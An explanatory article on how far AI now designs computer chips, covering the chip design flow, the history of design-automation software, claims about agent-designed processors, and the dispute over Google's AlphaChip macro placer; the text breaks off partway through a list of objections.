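# Is AI-designed computer hardware already in use? Software-driven chip design, quantum-level simulation and the speed of hardware progress

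## What has to be done to design a chip, and what would count as "AI-designed"?

Designing a chip means turning a description of what a circuit should do into exact shapes that a factory can print onto silicon. A large processor has billions of components, so engineers leave nearly all of the detail to electronic design automation (EDA), the software for designing and checking chips. Since about 2020, some companies have added machine learning to that software. In 2026, at least two startups reported that AI agents had produced whole processor designs. These agents are language models that run tools, read the results and decide what to do next. People call all of this "AI-designed", although the share of the work done by AI varies widely.

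A transistor is a switch that a voltage turns on and off. A logic gate is a handful of transistors that applies a fixed rule to its inputs, such as outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1. A wafer is the thin disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once. A mask is the stencil through which light prints one layer of the chip's pattern onto the wafer.

### A four-bit adder, from specification to tape-out

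A circuit that adds two four-bit numbers is small enough to follow through the whole design process. Its specification might require it to deliver the sum of two numbers between 0 and 15 within one nanosecond. The sum can reach 30, so the output needs five bits.

The circuit can add as people do on paper, column by column. Each column takes one bit from each number, *a* and *b*, and a carry *c* from the column to its right. Its sum bit is *a* ⊕ *b* ⊕ *c*, where ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The carry it passes on is (*a* AND *b*) OR (*c* AND (*a* ⊕ *b*)), which is 1 when at least two of the three inputs are 1. Each column uses five gates, so the four-column adder uses twenty. In *Lab 4*, a UC Riverside exercise, students build one column from transistors, test it, and then connect four copies.

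A professional would write register-transfer level (RTL) code instead of drawing any of this. RTL code describes what the circuit does in each clock cycle, in a language such as Verilog. For the adder, the essential line sets the output equal to *a* + *b*. Verification, the checking of a design against its specification before manufacture, can start at once, and a simulator can try all 256 pairs of inputs. Two 64-bit numbers have 2¹²⁸ possible pairs, too many for any computer to try, so for larger circuits engineers choose their tests carefully or use software that proves properties mathematically. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a report from the startup Verkor, cites common estimates that verification accounts for over half of the total spending on a chip.

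A synthesis program next translates the RTL into a netlist, the list of gates and larger blocks in the circuit and the connections between them. It takes the gates from a library of standard cells, small layouts that somebody has drawn and checked in advance. In a simple example from Fab Futures' course notes, *Layout & Fabrication*, one line of Verilog for "*a* and *b*" becomes a NAND gate (an AND gate with its output reversed) and an inverter that reverses the output back, six transistors in all. For the adder, the program has to choose how to handle the carries. Four columns in a row are compact but slow, because the last column cannot finish until the carry has passed through the other three. Extra gates can work out the carries in parallel, but they take up space and use power. Designers usually judge such trade-offs by power, performance and area (PPA) together.

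So far the adder has no physical layout. The documentation of OpenROAD, an open-source suite of layout programs, lists the physical stages in order. Floorplanning fixes the outline of the circuit, its pins and its power wires. Placement gives a position to every cell and to any macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memory arrays. Even twenty equal-sized cells can be arranged in twenty slots in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, and a bad arrangement means long wires, which slow the circuit and use more power. The software then builds a clock tree, the branching wires and amplifiers that bring the clock signal to every storage cell at nearly the same moment. Routing adds the metal wires between the cells, on several layers and under strict rules. In SkyWater's 130 nm process (the number names a manufacturing generation), wires on the lowest metal layer must be at least 0.14 micrometres wide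 and at least 0.14 micrometres apart, according to Fab Futures.

The final checks use the geometry as drawn, whereas earlier ones had to rely on estimates. Silicon Sprint's tutorial *Module 4* applies them to an encryption block. Software first computes the resistance and capacitance of the block's wiring, which has 161,601 segments in 27,332 connections. Static timing analysis then adds up the delays along the signal paths under nine combinations of manufacturing variation, temperature and voltage. The block met its 40 MHz target in all nine, but with slow transistors, at 100 °C and low voltage, the signals at fifteen pins changed too slowly and four outputs had too much to drive. The tutorial's remedy is to insert stronger amplifier cells, reroute the affected wires and run the analysis again. Other programs check for drops in supply voltage, compare every width and gap with the factory's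 rules, and reconstruct the circuit from the drawn shapes to check that it still matches the netlist.

The flow that York University teaches ends with a layout file in the GDSII format, which holds the shapes on every layer. In the tape-out, this file is sent to the foundry, the company that will make the chip. Fixing mistakes after this point is expensive. Krishna and colleagues write that a single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars. They add that a new leading-edge design costs well over $400 million and takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months.

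### Designing the circuit, developing the process, making the chip

Everything so far belongs to circuit design, which takes the transistor as given. In process development, engineers decide what materials, shape and dimensions a new generation of transistors will have, and what sequence of steps a factory can use to produce them. In manufacture, the factory carries out those steps. It deposits a layer of material, prints a pattern on it through a mask, etches away the unwanted parts, and starts on the next layer. Different companies often do these jobs. For example, NVIDIA designs processors, and TSMC develops the process and makes the chips.

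These jobs are connected by the process design kit, the package of rules, transistor models and standard cells that circuit designers use for a given process. A change in one job creates work in the other. For example, NVIDIA has to redesign roughly 2,500 to 3,000 cells whenever it adopts a new process, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*.

AI can be used in any of the three. Communications of the ACM reports that machine learning has been especially valuable at Intel for analysing yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, and has helped identify why units fail. This is AI in manufacture, and the circuit itself may have been designed without AI. In process development, a trained model could replace a slow physical simulation when engineers compare transistor shapes. The distinction between circuit design and process development matters for the pace of hardware progress,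 because better circuit design makes better use of the available transistors, while making transistors smaller requires process development.

### Four steps of automation

Within circuit design, four steps are enough to keep the claims apart.

1. **Software calculates and checks what people chose.** In static timing analysis, an engineer supplies the circuit and the program finds its slowest path.
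2. **Software searches for the best answer to a problem people posed.** OpenROAD looks for good positions for the cells in a netlist. People wrote the RTL and decided what "good" means.
3. **A trained model makes design choices inside a flow run by people.** NVIDIA uses such a model to lay out standard cells. Porting a cell library used to take eight to ten people weeks or months, and the company's Bill Dally told Communications of the ACM that one graphics processor now does it overnight.
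4. **A system goes from a written specification to a finished layout without help.** Verkor's agent started from a 219-word document and, as Krishna and colleagues report, produced the layout of a small processor in 12 hours.

Steps 2 and 3 are the hardest to tell apart. Both involve search, and a program that learns by trial and error on a single layout is not far from an ordinary optimiser. The difference is that at step 3 the rule for choosing comes from training rather than from a programmer. Whether people are involved is a poor guide to which step a tool belongs at. OpenROAD's developers describe their flow as autonomous, with no human in the loop and a 24-hour turnaround, but it still belongs at step 2 because it begins with RTL that somebody has already written.

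A difficulty with step 4 is how much the specification settles in advance. Verkor's 219-word specification called for a five-stage pipeline (an assembly line for instructions), a clock rate of 1.6 GHz, a particular way of building the registers and a particular set of layout tools. It also capped the average number of clock cycles per instruction at 1.5. Krishna and colleagues found that without this cap, the agent sometimes produced a significantly slower processor. So "without help" can only mean without help once the specification is written, and writing a good specification takes a fair amount of engineering judgement.

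To reach step 4, an agent also has to produce a valid layout. In *IC-Atlas*, Wong (2026) gave six agents 33 design tasks that ran from specification to layout and used independent programs to check their submissions. Only 25.0% of the final digital designs and 35.2% of the analog ones qualified.

Other papers also propose scales, but their levels don't match, so a claim to have reached "level 3" means almost nothing unless the scale is specified. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses levels 0 to 4, modelled on those for self-driving cars. At its level 3, agents carry out tasks while a person monitors. *Large Processor Chip Model* (2025) has three levels, and at level 3, the highest, a language model controls the whole process. *From Pragmas to Partners* (2026) uses levels 0 to 5 for high-level synthesis, the translation of ordinary program code into RTL. At its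 level 3, agents use tools under strong guardrails.

There is also a substantive disagreement about where learned layout belongs. Zang and colleagues place it at level 2, where AI makes suggestions but has no authority to act on them. Yet they also note that AlphaChip, Google's system for placing macros, has contributed to industrial tape-outs. If a model picks the positions and the chip is manufactured with them, the model has made a design choice, whoever approved it, and that belongs at step 3.

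### Simulated, taped out, working, in use

Whether AI-designed hardware is in use depends first on which step counts as AI design. If steps 1 and 2 count, practically every digital chip sold in recent decades qualifies. At step 3, the question is which parts of which chips a model designed, and whether it designed them better than the older software would have. There is less evidence for step 4. In December 2025, Zang and colleagues wrote that no agent built on a language model had yet taken an industrial-grade chip to tape-out without people. Verkor's March 2026 processor is a layout for ASAP7, a research kit that imitates a 7 nm process but that no factory uses for production.

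The answer also depends on how far the design has got. It may exist only in simulation. It may have been through tape-out, which shows that somebody would pay to make it. Chips may have been made and run in a laboratory, which shows that the circuit works physically. Or the chips may be in commercial use, doing ordinary work for a customer or for the company that owns them, which also requires them to be reliable and worth their price.

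Frostbite, a processor that a startup says AI agents designed, is at the simulated stage. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that it achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simpler type of processor core in tests run before any chip was made. On the 15 workloads without AI tuning, the figure was 3.83 times.

Redwood, which the startup Architect Labs announced in August 2026 as the first "fully AI-designed" chip that runs AI models, is harder to classify. Two people wrote the specification, and the company says its system generated all of the RTL, the verification code and the supporting software in under two weeks. The design runs AI models on an FPGA, a ready-made chip whose logic users can rewire by loading a file. This shows that the RTL works but does not test a layout for Redwood itself, so the physical half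 of the flow remains unproven, and the advertised 3.4-fold gain in performance per watt over an NVIDIA product is a projection for an 8 nm process. The analyst Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection", which seems right. On the question of what is in use, Redwood belongs with the simulated designs.

Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, is much further along as hardware than Redwood, but the part AI played in its design is much less clear. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip had taped out and that samples were running in the laboratory at their intended speed and power, with first deployment planned by the end of the year. In August Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) described an invitation to OpenAI's laboratories to inspect and benchmark it. OpenAI credits its models with speeding up "parts of the design and optimization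 process" but does not name the parts. That could mean a model choosing circuit layouts, or engineers getting help with their code.

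## How much of chip design did software do before machine learning?

By about 2000, software chose nearly all of the gates, cell positions and wires in an ordinary digital chip, following rules that programmers had written. Software had taken over the work one task at a time since the late 1950s, beginning with record-keeping.

### From hand-drawn masks to compiled layouts

One or two engineers with slide rules could design an early integrated circuit, according to the Computer History Museum. A layout person then made the masks on plastic sheets. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, few enough for people to draw every one.

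Computer designs became too large for hand-kept records before chip designs did. In *The Recording, Checking, and Printing of Logic Diagrams*, Kloomok, Case and Graff (1958) described how IBM used its 704 and 705 computers to help develop the 7000 series. An engineer sketched the logic on a form with room for 45 blocks. Clerks coded the sketch for punched cards, and a program added it to a magnetic tape that held the full history of the design. Other programs checked the logic against design rules, printed clean diagrams and found short routes for the wires between circuit cards. They wrote that the computer "does not replace the design judgment and knowledge of the engineer".

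Computers were already helping to design their successors in 1958. IBM later used programs running on its 7090 to help design System/360, as Spence, Griffith and colleagues reported in *Solid Logic Design Automation* (1964). A large processor grew from 9,000 logic circuits in the first of three technology eras to 90,000 in the second and 460,000 in the third, according to *Design Automation in IBM*, a 1981 history by Case, Correia and colleagues.

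Early chip designers needed to predict whether a circuit would work, because nobody can rewire a chip after manufacture. Larry Nagel and Donald Pederson at UC Berkeley wrote SPICE, a circuit simulator that they described in a 1973 report. The user lists the components and their connections. At each instant, SPICE finds the voltages at which the currents flowing into every junction add up to zero. A transistor's current is not proportional to its voltage, so the program starts from a guess, replaces each transistor's curve with a straight line near that guess, solves the resulting equations and repeats until the answer barely changes. Then it moves forward by a tiny step in time. If the simulation shows that the circuit fails, an engineer still has to design a better one.

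Layout software in the 1970s mostly stored what people had drawn. The systems were so expensive that full-time operators entered the data from handwritten layouts, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *CAD tools appear*. By 1978, Intel's 8086 had 29,000 transistors.

In 1979 Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway of Xerox published a textbook method that let people design chips without knowing the details of a factory. They expressed the layout rules as multiples of a single length, λ. A metal wire had to be at least 3λ wide, for example, and a factory with a finer process had a smaller λ.

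The same year, David Johannsen, Mead's student, described a silicon compiler, a program that generates a layout from a high-level description. His program assembled ready-made blocks such as registers and adders, stretching them until their connections lined up. The company he co-founded used this approach to design a 37,000-transistor chip for the MicroVAX computer in seven months. Designing it by hand would have taken an estimated three years. The method worked best on regular circuits of this kind. Gajski (2003) put silicon compilation on a retrospective list of "top flops" because not everything could be automated.

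The industry settled on a chain of separate programs for synthesis, placement and routing. Standard cells, which date from the 1960s, gave these programs a common set of parts. The programs soon became indispensable as transistor counts rose. Intel's 486 had 1.2 million transistors in 1989, and some chips had 20 million by 1995 (Spencer and Seitz, 1997, *Engines of Progress*). Seitz showed a one-page plot of a quarter-millimetre-wide piece of a chip, and plotting the whole chip at that scale would have taken 6,400 pages.

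### How logic synthesis turns RTL into gates

Suppose a burglar alarm should sound when it is on and either the door or the window is open. The RTL might specify that the circuit stores the value of (*on* AND *door*) OR (*on* AND *window*) at each clock tick. A synthesis program handles this in four stages.

1. **Translation.** The program creates a storage cell for the value that has to survive from one clock cycle to the next. The rest becomes generic logic, here two AND gates and an OR gate. Built literally, these three gates take 18 transistors.
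2. **Simplification.** The rules of Boolean algebra allow the program to take out the common factor, giving *on* AND (*door* OR *window*). This needs two gates and 12 transistors.
3. **Mapping.** The program covers the logic with cells from the factory's library. Many libraries have a six-transistor cell that computes the opposite of this expression in one go. With a two-transistor inverter after it, the total is eight.
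4. **Timing repair.** If a signal would arrive too late, the program substitutes larger, faster cells or rearranges the logic, which costs area and power.

No program can try every equivalent arrangement of a large circuit, so synthesis relies on rules of thumb that usually give a good result. Commercial synthesis packages appeared in the 1980s. University research stimulated their development, according to the Computer History Museum's *1966*.

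Many people expected the starting point to move up again, from RTL to ordinary program code. About 15 years after this had seemed inevitable, it still had not happened, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Does System Design Still Need Abstraction?*

### How simulated annealing places the cells

A placement program needs a number that tells it how good an arrangement is. The wires do not exist yet, so the usual substitute is half-perimeter wirelength. For each net, meaning a set of pins that must be joined together, the program draws the smallest upright rectangle that contains all the pins and adds its width to its height:

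length = (max *x* − min *x*) + (max *y* − min *y*)

A net with pins at (0,0), (4,1) and (2,5) spans 4 units horizontally and 5 vertically, so its estimated length is 4 + 5 = 9. Moving the third pin to (2,2) reduces the estimate to 4 + 2 = 6. For two or three pins, the estimate equals the length of the shortest connection made of horizontal and vertical wires. With more pins, the real wire may be longer, and the estimate doesn't account for crowding.

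The program adds up the lengths of all the nets. Since a cell usually belongs to several nets, a move that shortens one may lengthen others. A program that accepts only improvements soon reaches an arrangement that no single move can improve, even though a much better one exists elsewhere. In 1983 Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi of IBM published a way round this, simulated annealing, named after the slow cooling of metal. It works as follows:

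1. Start with any arrangement and a high "temperature" *T*.
2. Move a cell or swap two cells at random, and calculate the change Δ in total length.
3. If Δ is zero or negative, keep the move. If Δ is positive, keep it with probability exp(−Δ/*T*).
4. After many such trials, lower *T* slightly and continue, until almost no moves succeed.

A move that adds 2 to the total length has a probability of exp(−2/4) = 0.61 of being kept at *T* = 4, but only exp(−2/0.5) = 0.02 at *T* = 0.5. Lowering *T* by 5% each round takes it from 4 to 0.5 in 41 rounds. The cells move widely at first, and later changes are mostly small improvements. Intel used a program of this kind, TimberWolf from UC Berkeley, to place standard cells in its 386 processor of 1985, which had 275,000 transistors.

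Annealing is slow because every cell needs many trial moves. For designs with millions of cells, tools moved to analytical placement. This method treats positions as continuous numbers and minimises a smooth approximation of the wirelength, with a penalty for overcrowding. Annealing remained practical for arranging a few hundred macros, the job Google later gave to a learned system.

### Routing the wires and checking the timing

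Maze-running, which C. Lee of Bell Laboratories set out in detail, finds a route for one wire. The program divides the surface into squares and labels the starting square 0, its free neighbours 1, their free neighbours 2 and so on until it reaches the target. It then follows the numbers back down to trace a shortest route. The method finds a route if one exists, but each finished wire can block the next.

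On IBM's circuit boards of the 1960s, people could add the connections that software had left unfinished as loose "yellow" wires, but this is not possible on chips. Case and colleagues reported that IBM's later programs completed 96% of the connections on more than nine-tenths of the chips, using one to two hours of mainframe time for placement and wiring. Engineers added the last few connections with interactive editing programs.

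Static timing analysis then checks the circuit's speed without simulating any particular input. A gate's output is ready when its last input has arrived and the gate's own delay has passed. If two inputs arrive at 0.30 and 0.45 nanoseconds and the gate takes 0.10, the output is ready at 0.55. If the next storage cell must receive it by 0.50, the circuit is 0.05 nanoseconds too slow.

Taking the gates one by one requires much less work than calculating every path. A circuit with 20 stages of two gates each, in which both gates of a stage feed both gates of the next, has only 40 gates but about a million paths. IBM wrote a program in the late 1960s that calculated every path, but engineers seldom used it because it ran for so long and printed so much. A later IBM program by Hitchcock and his coworkers went gate by gate instead. However, this shortcut can report a slow path that no combination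 of inputs would ever use.

### The first "AI" in chip design

In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers tried to automate the judgement of experienced designers with expert systems, which are programs that apply if-then rules. These were the first chip-design tools to be called "AI". TALIB, from Carnegie Mellon University, used more than 1,200 rules to produce mask layouts. ULYSSES, also from Carnegie Mellon, treated design programs as sources of knowledge and scheduled their use, similar to what an AI agent does today. But people had to write the rules, so expert systems belong with the older software at step 2 of automation.

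### What did the software save?

The best-known estimate comes from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a forecast that industry experts revised regularly. ITRS's *Design* (2001) estimated that designing a chip for a handheld organiser cost about $15 million, and would have cost $342 million without the innovations in design since 1993.

At the roadmap's request, the research firm Gartner/Dataquest measured how much an engineer could design in 1990, which was 4,000 gates a year. It then estimated how much each later innovation had raised this figure, arriving at 91,000 for 2001. The chip had three million gates, so designing it would take 33 years of engineers' time at the 2001 rate and 750 at the 1990 rate. Based on the roadmap's growth rates for pay and software prices, an engineer cost roughly $460,000 a year by 2001, including overheads and tools. The design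 would therefore cost about $15 million at the 2001 rate and $345 million at the 1990 rate.

The claimed saving is therefore only the ratio of two productivity figures, about 23 to 1. Nobody priced a real project done the old way. In ITRS's *Design* (2011), the ratio had reached 300 to 1, with a hardware design cost of $25.7 million instead of $7.7 billion. Rather than pay $7.7 billion, a company would have built a simpler chip, an outcome that ITRS itself mentions.

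The 2011 edition lists the changes behind the ratio:

| Year | Change | Productivity multiplied by | Gates per designer per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | – | 4,000 |
| 1993 | Placement and routing by the design team | 1.39 | 5,550 |
| 1995 | Engineers who handle a block from RTL to layout | 1.64 | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 4.40 | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 1.39 | 56,000 |
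| 2001 | Integrated synthesis and layout tools | 1.64 | 91,000 |
| 2003 | Integrated verification tools | 1.38 | 125,000 |
| 2005 | Modelling above the level of RTL | 1.60 | 200,000 |
| 2007 | Reuse of very large blocks | 3.00 | 600,000 |
| 2009 | Many identical processor cores | 2.00 | 1,200,000 |

The improvements listed for 1993, 2001, 2003 and 2005 are mainly in software, and together they multiply productivity by 5. The three kinds of reuse multiply it by 18. On these figures, most of the gain came from reusing existing designs. But engineers need good software to fit old blocks into a new chip, so some of the gain from reuse also depends on software. The table also understates software's contribution because its starting point already includes design in RTL, which leaves out the savings from SPICE and early synthesis.

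There are stronger reasons to distrust the individual numbers. In 2001 ITRS forecast a gain of 37.5% from an "intelligent testbench" in 2003 and 60% from system-level design in 2005. The 2011 edition lists the same percentages for the same years as past achievements, but under different names, and moves the intelligent testbench to 2012, still at 37.5%. It looks as though nobody measured these gains afterwards. A Japanese working group estimated productivity in 1999 at 6 times Gartner/Dataquest's figure for new logic and 12 times its figure for reused logic. Design & Reuse's press release *DAC 2011* (2011) reported complaints that the famous cost chart rested on one company's inputs and a single design, although the release's writer considered the data accurate.

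A more direct approach is to run old and new software on the same circuit. *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology* (Kahng, Lee and Li, 2016) did this with versions of a leading placement and routing tool released between 2010 and 2015. On three small designs in a 45 nm process, the oldest version's layouts had 13% more wire and used 9% more power on average than the newest version's. On one design in a 28 nm process, the two older versions left more than 5,000 violations of the layout rules. These results suggest that newer tools bring modest gains on an established process and can be necessary on a new one. They give little evidence of how many engineers the tools replaced.

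### The productivity gap

In the 1990s the chip industry worried that design software was improving too slowly. Spencer and Seitz presented a chart in which chip complexity grew by about 60% a year and designer productivity by about 20%, figures agreed on by a group of experts from industry, government and universities. At those rates the gap widens tenfold every eight years. *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (Foster, 2013) cites a 1997 warning from SEMATECH, the American chip makers' research consortium, that put the two growth rates at 40% and 20%.

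Foster thinks the industry never felt the effects. The productivity figures in the roadmap's own table partly explain why, since they rise by 31% a year from 1990 to 2011, well above the feared 20%, mostly because of reuse. But in 2011 ITRS still called design cost the greatest threat to continued progress. Kahng and colleagues also describe a different gap. From 2007, each new process could fit twice as many transistors into a given area, but leading products achieved only about 1.6 times as many, so companies could finish their designs but were not using all the density the process allowed.

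### What people still decided

People wrote the specification and chose the architecture, including the number of processor cores, the amount of memory beside them and how instructions would flow through them. They usually drew up the floorplan, placing the macros by hand before software placed the much more numerous standard cells. If the timing failed, an engineer had to work out whether the cause was the floorplan, the RTL or an unrealistic target. *21st Century Digital Design Tools*, published by NVIDIA in 2013, described "months of delay and considerable labor" between the final RTL and tape-out.

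Engineers also chose the tools' settings, such as how densely to pack the cells and how far to favor speed over saving power. The effects were hard to predict, so teams ran the same design many times with different settings. Kahng and colleagues suggested using machine learning to predict the results and find good settings in advance.

Finally, a person had to decide when to stop improving the layout. Programs built on rules of thumb cannot normally prove that a layout is the best possible, so another run might find a better one. The ITRS suggested in 2001 that a week of design time was worth roughly 1% in clock speed, because competitors' chips kept improving at about that rate. By that reckoning, another month of work on the layout was worthwhile only if it made the chip about 4% faster.

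## Does Google's machine-learning system lay out chips better than people do?

AlphaChip is a Google program that learned by trial and error to place macros. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several of its own chips, including three generations of the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), its AI processor. AlphaChip did slightly better than human engineers in Google's comparisons, but people did better on most of the larger designs in outside tests on public circuits. Simulated annealing, the method from 1983, usually produced layouts with less wire than AlphaChip's in those tests and took far less computing.

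### How AlphaChip places a block

Engineers divide a large processor into dozens of blocks, and AlphaChip works on one block at a time. A block in a TPU has up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, describe the procedure, which runs as follows:

1. A partitioning program groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters, and AlphaChip lays a grid over the block, on average about 30 rows by 30 columns.
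2. AlphaChip treats the netlist as a graph. Each macro or cluster is a node, and an edge joins two nodes that have a connection. Every node starts with a few numbers for its type, size and position.
3. A graph neural network updates these numbers. It computes new values for each edge from the two nodes at its ends, then gives each node the average of its edges. After several rounds, the numbers for a memory also carry information about its neighbours and their neighbours.
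4. A second network places the macros one at a time, largest first. It assigns a probability to every grid square, rules out squares where the macro would overlap another or make the area too dense, and draws one of the remaining squares at random according to the probabilities.
5. After the last macro, a simpler program places the clusters of small cells. It treats connections as springs that pull clusters together, and it pushes overlapping clusters apart.
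6. AlphaChip receives its reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the networks so that choices that led to better rewards than expected become more likely. Then the next attempt begins with an empty grid.

The reward is zero until the layout is complete. It is then

reward = −wirelength − λ × congestion − γ × density

Wirelength here is the half-perimeter estimate, scaled to a small number. Congestion measures how full the wiring tracks are in the most crowded tenth of the grid squares. Density measures how tightly the components are packed. Mirhoseini and colleagues set both λ and γ to 0.01.

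*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, had no density term in its reward because the ban on overfull squares already limited density. For one TPU block, AlphaChip's layout had a wirelength of 0.047 and a congestion of 0.87, so its reward was −(0.047 + 0.01 × 0.87) = −0.0557. The best layout from annealing had a wirelength of 0.048 and a congestion of 1.21, for a reward of −0.0601. AlphaChip scored higher on this block mainly because its layout was less congested.

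The formula leaves out signal timing and power. Commercial software can measure them, but it may take up to 72 hours per layout, and training needs tens of thousands of layouts. The reward is therefore a proxy for what the designers want.

After AlphaChip finishes, commercial software locks the macros in position and places the real standard cells around them. For the first production TPU, an outside company then did the detailed routing and built the clock tree. AlphaChip therefore sets only where the macros go in some of a chip's blocks.

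### What pre-training is meant to add

Annealing starts from scratch on every new block, whereas AlphaChip can train on old blocks first (pre-training) and then continue training on the new one. For their main results, Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained it on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours, then trained it for up to six hours on each new block. After pre-training, it can also place a new block in under a second with no further training, but the placement is worse.

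In Google's experiments, a pre-trained system given 12 more hours of training produced better layouts than one trained from scratch for 24 hours. Pre-training on 20 blocks worked better than pre-training on two or five. On Ariane, an open-source processor core, the pre-trained version reached its final layout more than 30 hours sooner than the version trained from scratch. These comparisons all used the proxy score, so they do not show how much pre-training improved the timing or power of a finished block.

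### Google's comparison with its own engineers

The 2020 preprint and the 2021 paper contain the same results for five TPU blocks that AlphaChip had not seen in training. The engineers' layouts came from the previous TPU, which Google had already put into production. In each pair below, the first number is for the engineers and the second is for AlphaChip, and lower is better.

| Block | Lateness of the latest signal (ps) | Total lateness (ns) | Power (W) | Wire (m) |
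|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 / 84 | 47.6 / 23.3 | 3.74 / 3.59 | 51.12 / 51.29 |
| 2 | 75 / 59 | 98.1 / 170 | 3.56 / 3.13 | 62.92 / 59.11 |
| 3 | 18 / 11 | 0.2 / 2.2 | 1.42 / 1.38 | 20.74 / 20.80 |
| 4 | 58 / 52 | 17.9 / 0.7 | 2.17 / 2.21 | 29.16 / 28.50 |
| 5 | 107 / 68 | 97.2 / 141.0 | 3.23 / 3.28 | 37.99 / 36.59 |

AlphaChip did better than the engineers on the latest signal in all five blocks, on power and wire in three, and on total lateness in only two. Over the five blocks, its layouts used about 4% less power and 3% less wire, but without block 2 both savings fall to about 1%. The engineers supplied their own figures, possibly from a slightly different version of the measuring software. The two look about equal on quality, with one good win for AlphaChip.

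Mirhoseini and colleagues make a larger claim about time, comparing AlphaChip's six hours with "several months" of human work, although they had written "several weeks" in the preprint. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, objects that the six hours leave out pre-training, and that nobody has explained what the engineers were doing during those weeks or months. They may have been waiting for other teams to change the circuit. He also quotes Google's statement that the engineers used commercial placement software, so AlphaChip was being compared with people and software together. Leaving out pre-training matters less than he suggests, because 48 hours of it can serve many blocks.

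Google also compared AlphaChip with two kinds of older software. The first was RePlAce, an analytical placer from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), whose layouts for three of the five blocks were too slow or too congested to use. The second was simulated annealing, which Google ran 80 times on each block, for 18 hours each time. Its best layouts had on average 14.4% more wire and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip's. The dispute later centred on these two results.

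*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) describes an unpublished study from May 2020 that offers better evidence for AlphaChip. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the engineer responsible ranked finished layouts without knowing which method had made them, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three. Against another, it won on 15, lost on one and tied on four. AlphaChip produced the best layout most often, followed by human experts. Goldie and colleagues do not report how often it beat the humans, and they say software licences forbid them to publish comparisons with the commercial tools.

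### Which chips use AlphaChip's layouts

Google said in 2021 that it had used the method in production, in an update to Goldie and Mirhoseini (2020), in *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Goldie and colleagues later gave the counts:

| Chip | Date | AlphaChip layouts |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | Tape-out, August 2020 | 10 |
| TPU v5p | Tape-out, September 2021 | 15 |
| Trillium (sixth-generation TPU) | Tape-out, October 2022 | 25 |
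| Axion, a general-purpose data-centre processor | Adoption, March 2024 | 7 |

They add that other chips at Google's parent company, Alphabet, use the method but remain confidential. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, AlphaChip has supplied more of the floorplan in each new TPU generation. The chip company MediaTek has extended the method and combined it with standard industry practice. MediaTek names no chips in its statement, so it is hard to tell how much of its layout is AlphaChip's work.

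Commercial use shows that the layouts were good enough, but not that another method would have done worse. In the first production run, Google used simulated annealing to refine AlphaChip's layouts, which shortened the wires by about 1%. Google later replaced this with a faster step that adjusts only the macros' orientation.

Markov suggests that Google may have used an inferior in-house method on blocks that do not limit the chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, since the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project and its engineers took a long time to trust AlphaChip. That is a good reason to doubt that the layouts were much worse than the alternatives, but a weaker reason to doubt that they were about equal.

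### How the dispute developed

The first challenge came from a second group of Google researchers and outside co-authors, whose paper *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement* argued that the annealing program in the *Nature* comparison had been too weak. That program could swap two macros, flip one, or shift one to a neighbouring square. The second group also let it move a macro a long way and shuffle several at once. Markov reports that annealing then beat AlphaChip on AlphaChip's own proxy score, in less time.

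The same group thought Google had handicapped RePlAce by giving it clusters of cells instead of the full netlist, on which it works best. They tested RePlAce and AlphaChip on 17 public circuits from IBM. On one, RePlAce's layout had a wirelength of 27.5 and AlphaChip's had 44.1, partly because AlphaChip had spread small macros over a coarse grid.

Google declined to publish the paper in February 2022. Goldie and colleagues say an independent committee found that the paper's experiments did not support its conclusions. They also say they gave the committee scripts with which AlphaChip beat the improved annealing.

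Google had begun to release its code the month before. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at UCSD used it for an outside test, which they presented at a conference. They rewrote two components that Google had released only in compiled form. A commercial placer from Cadence produced the best layouts, followed by annealing and then Google's code. Markov reports that their Ariane design took Cadence's program three minutes, annealing 12.5 hours and Google's code 32 hours.

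The released code also contains a step that the *Nature* paper doesn't describe. According to TILOS's *Our Progress*, the clustering program received a starting position for every component. These positions came from commercial design software, which raised the suspicion that AlphaChip owed some of its success to a competitor's layout. The UCSD group found that using them improved important measures by 7–10%. Goldie and colleagues reply that the positions only helped to even out the size of the clusters, and that the wire length on one TPU block was 5,133 units without them and 5,176 with them.

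In a June 2023 critique, Markov combined the two studies and concluded that errors in conduct, analysis and reporting had undermined the *Nature* paper. *Nature* opened an investigation and a second round of peer review. It published an addendum in September 2024, when Google also released a pre-trained version of the program. Goldie and colleagues say an editor wrote to them that "there is little that actually needs correcting". A new version of Markov's article appeared in November 2024 as *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*.

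Hardly anyone in this dispute is neutral. Goldie and colleagues are defending their own invention. Kahng helped to write RePlAce and reviewed the *Nature* paper. Markov co-wrote *Stronger Baselines*, one of the two studies he assessed, and Goldie and colleagues say he disclosed neither this nor his job at Synopsys, which sells competing software.

Their reply to the UCSD test, also from November 2024, is more useful because most of it can be checked. They make five main objections:

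- The UCSD group did no pre-training. Goldie and colleagues compare this to judging AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, by a version that had never seen a game.
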